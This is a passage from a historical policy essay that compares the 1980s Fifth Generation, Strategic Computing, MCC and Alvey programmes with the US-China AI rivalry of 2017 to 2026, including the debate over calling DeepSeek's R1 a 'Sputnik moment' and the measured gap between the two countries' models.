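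Ostler (1990), in *The Alvey Programme*, a review of a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, agreed that panic over the Tokyo conference was not the only reason for Alvey. Ostler had worked in the government office that ran Alvey's successor, so he knew the programme well but was not a detached observer. The timing of the research council's planned cuts supports his view. Clarke and Thomas needed a large proposal regardless of the conference, but the conference made it easier to get ministers and company directors to listen.

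### How the four projects ended

A fair comparison requires judging every programme, Western or Japanese, by whether it did what its founders said it would do.

| | Money | What its founders wanted | What they had to show for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | About ¥54 billion of public money over eleven years | A parallel reasoning machine that people could talk to | Experimental parallel machines, with no general ability to converse |
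| Strategic Computing | About $1 billion of public money over ten years | Machine intelligence, shown in three military systems | Advances in parallel computing and speech recognition, but no machine intelligence |
| MCC | About $300 million in its first eight years, mostly from companies | Shared research that would keep members competitive | Some useful technology and a changing membership |
| Alvey | £350 million planned, £200 million of it public | A stronger British computer industry | Many research partnerships, but no recovery in the industry |

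ICOT largely met its engineering target. It presented five parallel machines at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992, the largest with 512 processors. Together they had about 1,000 processors, the number the planners had wanted in a single prototype. The fastest could exceed 100 million logical inferences a second, the lower end of the target set in 1981. Researchers used one of the machines to settle open mathematical questions about quasigroups, algebraic structures whose multiplication tables contain each symbol exactly once in every row and column. This work was far from the uses that had interested MITI.

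The broader goals fared much worse. ICOT did not produce a computer that could hold a conversation or write its own programs. The companies did not turn its parallel machines into a successful line of products, and MITI eventually gave the software away. John McCarthy had predicted much of this in 1983. The project did train several hundred researchers and produce a body of work on parallel logic programming, but MITI, as a trade ministry, could reasonably have hoped for more.

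Strategic Computing had a similar record. Its planners wanted a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its target and report back. The vehicle built by the defence contractor Martin Marietta could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. Speech recognition went better. By 1988 Sphinx, a DARPA-funded program at Carnegie Mellon University, could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, while DARPA's final goal was 10,000.

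The programme also supported the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Scientists found it useful for numerical problems, but its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed at what made it distinctive. DARPA had expected better chips to lead to better computers, which would run better AI for military systems, but the advances did not build on one another in this way. Managers kept the parts that were working and continued under the name "high performance computing", without the promise of machine intelligence.

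MCC is harder to judge, because its members wanted different things from it and kept some of the results to themselves. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, so that programs could draw on common sense. McCarthy had found nobody at ICOT working on this problem. Lenat moved Cyc to a separate company in the mid-1990s, and MCC's board voted to close the consortium in 2000. It had lasted seventeen years, a respectable time for an organisation that relied on competitors to keep funding it. But there is little sign that it changed the standing of the American computer industry, whose greatest successes in those years came from companies such as Intel and Microsoft that did not depend on it.

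Alvey did get companies and universities to work together. By the end of 1986 its managers had committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 firms. But Keliher argued in 1987 that large defence and telecommunications companies had shaped the programme around their own short-term interests and become more dependent on government. Most of the research could not have reached the market by then, so his criticism of how decisions were made is better supported than any verdict on results.

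Oakley's memoir was almost as critical. He regretted spending so much on chips, and admitted that buying researchers a new and untried British computer for patriotic reasons had been an expensive mistake. After Alvey the government offered less than £60 million over three years for similar research, according to Ostler, who thought it incoherent to build up a research community and then remove most of its funding. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind ICOT, bought 80 per cent of ICL. The sale is hard to reconcile with Alvey's main purpose, though it does not prove that the programme did harm, since ICL had nearly collapsed in 1981 and had relied on Fujitsu's technology ever since.

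### Why ordinary processors won

ICOT and the American makers of Lisp machines both expected AI programs to need specialized processors, with circuits that did in one step what an ordinary processor did in several. This was sensible in the early 1980s. DARPA's planners meant to buy 25 to 40 Lisp machines a year for their researchers and to pay for a new model ten times as fast.

Specialised processors struggled to keep their lead over ordinary ones. If a specialised processor started out five times as fast, and ordinary processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, they would catch up in about three and a half years. A small manufacturer could easily spend most of that time designing its next model. Intel could spread the cost of a new design over millions of chips, while the makers of Lisp machines sold only a few thousand computers in total. Software reduced the advantage further.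 In 1983 the computer scientist David H. D. Warren worked out an efficient way to translate Prolog into simple instructions, which let it run well on ordinary machines. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in about 1987.

At least one of DARPA's advisers had partly foreseen this. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s, sat on a Pentagon panel that reviewed Strategic Computing in 1984. He recommended that the military concentrate on powerful microcomputers, which companies were already improving for the commercial market. Kahn had given little thought to personal computers when he planned the programme, and Roland and Shiman point out that companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars.

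Parallel computing survived, but the machines increasingly used standard parts. In 1991 Thinking Machines replaced the custom processors of the Connection Machine with commercial processors of a type used in office workstations. After the main Fifth Generation project ended, MITI paid for two more years of work at ICOT, and the researchers spent part of that time making their parallel logic language run on ordinary Unix computers.

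## The Sputnik comparison in the rivalry with China over AI, 2017 to 2026

By the 2010s, Americans who worried about falling behind in technology usually feared China rather than Japan, but they still drew comparisons with Sputnik. In 2011 President Obama spoke of "our generation's Sputnik moment" when he asked Congress for more research money. In 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, said a Chinese hypersonic missile test was very close to a Sputnik moment.

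People began applying the Sputnik comparison to AI in 2017. That July, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months later the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Is China leaping past us?* (2017), a commentary that began with the shock of Sputnik.

Garvey, who had dismissed Japan's project as an "empty threat", conceded in 2018 that the Chinese one "may have some substance behind it". He pointed to the 2017 plan, whose goal he described as "world domination in AI", and to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces. In the plan, China used milder language than "domination" but openly stated that it meant to lead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, warned that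 China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The following year the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

### DeepSeek's model and what people asked for

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, though training it had apparently taken much less computation.

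On 26 January 2025, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, posted a single sentence: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*).

Alex Rampell, a partner at the same firm, did make policy recommendations in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), published five days later. He called the analogy "a bit imprecise" and said it probably understated the event. He wrote that software can spread around the world at once, and that whoever controls AI will influence what people believe about history and politics. He wanted the United States to encourage open-source models and keep regulation light, and he welcomed President Trump's decision to scrap Biden's executive orders on AI. Such policies would benefit investors in AI start-ups.

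On 27 January, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that the news from China "has been called AI's 'Sputnik moment' for America" (*Artificial Intelligence*, *Congressional Record*, 2025). He hoped that Congress would continue its bipartisan work on AI, and warned that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead.

The next day, in a speech that his office published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer called DeepSeek "a wakeup call that Congress desperately needs". He was more afraid that China would be first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. He asked for "the legislation" and "the investments necessary for the U.S. to win", but named no bill or sum. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had made a more specific proposal in 1983, for a national laboratory.

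Schumer also spoke of "today's announcement", although R1 had been public for a week. The news that day was that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. Many politicians probably noticed the model because of the crash.

### Winning the race as official policy

The Trump administration had already adopted the language of a race. On 23 January 2025, three days before Andreessen's post, Trump signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The same week, he announced Stargate, a plan by private companies to spend $500 billion on data centres. Both came before the post, so its Sputnik comparison cannot have prompted them.

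Officials used DeepSeek to defend what they were already doing. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said DeepSeek made the repeal of Biden's order more important because it had "hamstrung American AI companies", according to the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*. Trump and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called DeepSeek's R1 model a wake-up call.

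In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose introduction recalled that Americans had won the space race. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research, and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. Keyworth had rejected the same comparison when he was Reagan's science adviser.

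The House science committee, which had heard Feigenbaum in 1983, also heard testimony on the Sputnik comparison. Fist (2025), a witness from the Institute for Progress think tank, headed part of his testimony "Was DeepSeek a 'Sputnik moment'?" and then recommended policies on research, energy and skilled workers.

By 2026 the administration was complaining about copying as well as competition. In an April memorandum, the White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", which means training one's own model on a rival model's answers to a very large number of questions. In September Ben Berkowitz of Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Trump said beating China was the main thing that mattered in the AI race.

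### Objections to the comparison

Chinese state media rejected the label. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published on 13 July, described a Sputnik moment as a shock that "justifies zero-sum bloc confrontation". It contrasted DeepSeek, which had given its model away, with the Soviet Union and the United States, which had kept their best technology within their own blocs. The article traced this openness to Chinese traditions of harmony and shared benefit, and said that China's aim in innovating was not to outcompete rivals.

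The point about openness is fair, because DeepSeek published its weights. The claim about China's motives is harder to accept, because the article's own list of Chinese breakthroughs put hypersonic systems next to AI, and the state news agency Xinhua had celebrated R1 in February 2025 for putting China in the lead.

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder quoted that Xinhua report in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). They compared American official texts, Chinese state media and online discussions in both countries, and concluded that "who is winning?" was the wrong question. They argued that governments use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and that the results then serve as evidence for the race and justify more of both.

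Their clearest example is the Nvidia H800, a chip with reduced capabilities that export rules at the time allowed the company to sell to China. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, and American officials and Chinese state media both took its success as support for their country's existing policy. The Americans saw evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media saw evidence that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu were less triumphant and pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

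This account of how officials use rivalry fits the 1980s well, since DARPA's director admitted using a Japanese threat he did not believe in. But Liu and Widder go too far when they write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". The American and Chinese governments both say they want to lead, and outsiders can measure how their countries' models perform.

The technology investor Kevin Xu objected on different grounds in ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025), a discussion among seven contributors. Sputnik had surprised Americans partly because the Soviet space programme was secret. DeepSeek had described its advances in published papers, but hardly anyone in the United States had read them. Xu called this an "attention failure", of which Schumer's week-old announcement is a good example. Paying closer attention to Chinese research would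 cost much less than a national programme.

### The case for taking the comparison seriously

Fareed Zakaria argued in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the episode was in some ways "a much bigger deal than Sputnik". The Soviet Union was ahead in space, but few people thought its whole economy was more advanced than America's, whereas China competes across many industries. Michael Dunne, a car industry consultant, told ChinaFile that the Chinese carmaker BYD expected to sell 80,000 vehicles in Mexico in 2025, after selling none in 2020, and that Mexican dealers were looking for the "next Toyota". Success with cars made claims about computers more believable, as it had for Japan in the 1980s.

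Outsiders have also often underestimated China. SCCEI's *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated* describes a conference where scholars at Stanford discussed how Chinese progress had repeatedly surprised governments, markets and analysts. If forecasters keep making the same mistake, a slightly exaggerated alarm may bring them closer to the truth. In June 2025 the semiconductor analyst Doug O'Laughlin thought Huawei's new cluster of 384 AI chips could match or beat Nvidia's best system, though it used more electricity. He likened it to the rocket that carried Sputnik.

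The Japanese case has no real counterpart to the argument that China could create serious security risks without ever overtaking the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made this argument in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (July 2026), after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, probably the best open-weight model at the time. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model fairly easily, which becomes dangerous once models can break into computer systems on their own.

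A small lead in AI could also become a large one if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which would make losing even a few months more serious. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had argued instead that a lead in reasoning computers would spread to other industries.

Together these points strongly support treating China as a serious competitor, but they give less support for copying the response to Sputnik, because none of them shows that the United States lacks a large research effort. McGuire himself proposed denying Chinese companies American computing power, on which he thought they were becoming more dependent.

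### How large the gap is, and what the two governments are discussing

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the research group Epoch AI. On its index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In July 2026, McGuire estimated the gap at six to eight months.

Other measures made the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record.

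The measured gap widened within weeks. At the end of October, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng described the result in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth, down from fourth under the old version. Qi thought the new test might have exposed a difference that easier ones had hidden. That is plausible, because two models that both answer nearly everything correctly will have similar scores even if one is much more capable. The widening in late 2026 is therefore partly due to the change of test, though the American lead itself is clear.

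Counting months also obscures a distinction that tilmanr and Schaeffer drew in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026) between what China can do with its own chips, people and data and what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. A country that is seven months behind because it copies would fall further back without that access, but would also find it easier to catch up if the leader slowed down.

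The two governments have begun to talk about AI while competing over it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would qualify. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

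### Japan in the 1980s and China today

Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, called the response to Japan the first AI arms race and drew policy lessons from it for the contest with China. The term fits the rhetoric of the 1980s better than the programmes, most of which were not only responses to Japan. His 2018 essay offers a useful lesson, that Americans called the Japanese project a failure but held none of the Western programmes to the same standard.

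| | Sputnik, 1957 | Fifth Generation project, 1983 | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other country had | A satellite in orbit | A ten-year plan and about forty researchers | A model anyone could download |
| Who was ahead | The Soviet Union | The United States, by an estimated two or three years | The United States, by some months |
| Relationship with the US | Military rival | Ally and commercial competitor | Strategic rival and trading partner |
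| Access to the results | Secret | Largely open | Open weights and published papers |
| Main source of American money | Government | Government and companies | Companies |

R1 resembles Sputnik more than the Fifth Generation project does in one respect, because it already worked when Americans reacted to it. Radio amateurs could hear the satellite and programmers could test the model, whereas in 1983 Americans were reacting to a plan, and McCarthy could reasonably doubt that Japan would make the discoveries it needed.

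The parallel with Japan also fails politically. Americans feared that Japan, an ally under a security treaty, would take their markets, whereas China is a nuclear-armed rival, so a lead in AI could affect the military balance. But the United States trades far more with China than it ever did with the Soviet Union, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Washington did not want to decouple.

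The civilian character of the two efforts is harder to compare. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, wrote that greater competitiveness "was never the goal" of the Fifth Generation project and that it was meant to benefit the international community. That claim is too strong, given the ambitions of MITI's planners, but the project had no military purpose. Donahue explains in *The Next Generation Computer* that American visitors misjudged the project because they expected it to share the aims of American AI research. DeepSeek is a private company and was at least as open as ICOT. The military concern comes from the Chinese state's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes, which would apply to DeepSeek's work whatever its founders intended.

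The comparison holds well in that both alarms came from the country that was ahead. In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the American lead was shrinking, and people who worry about China now say much the same. Estimates of the lead are better today because researchers can give the same test to both countries' models, while the 1983 figure of two or three years was an informed guess.

In both periods, the alarm also helped people with an interest in the outcome, though they asked for different things. Feigenbaum, whose field depended on government grants, wanted a public laboratory. Rampell, whose firm invested in start-ups, wanted less regulation. Schumer first asked for public investment. Later, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, he used the race to oppose sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Their interests don't make any of them wrong, but calling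 an event a Sputnik moment does little to settle which policy is right when people can draw such different policies from it.

Private investment is the largest difference from the 1980s. The Fifth Generation project cost about $417 million over its lifetime, according to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in a single year, according to the Stanford figures that Caixin Global reported. At that rate, investors would match the entire ten-year budget of Strategic Computing in less than a day and a half, or in less than a week after adjusting for inflation. The investment figure covers much more than research, but a public programme on the 1980s scale would still add very little to it. The US government now has more influence through export controls on chips, rules for AI companies, and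 permits for power stations and data centres than through such spending.
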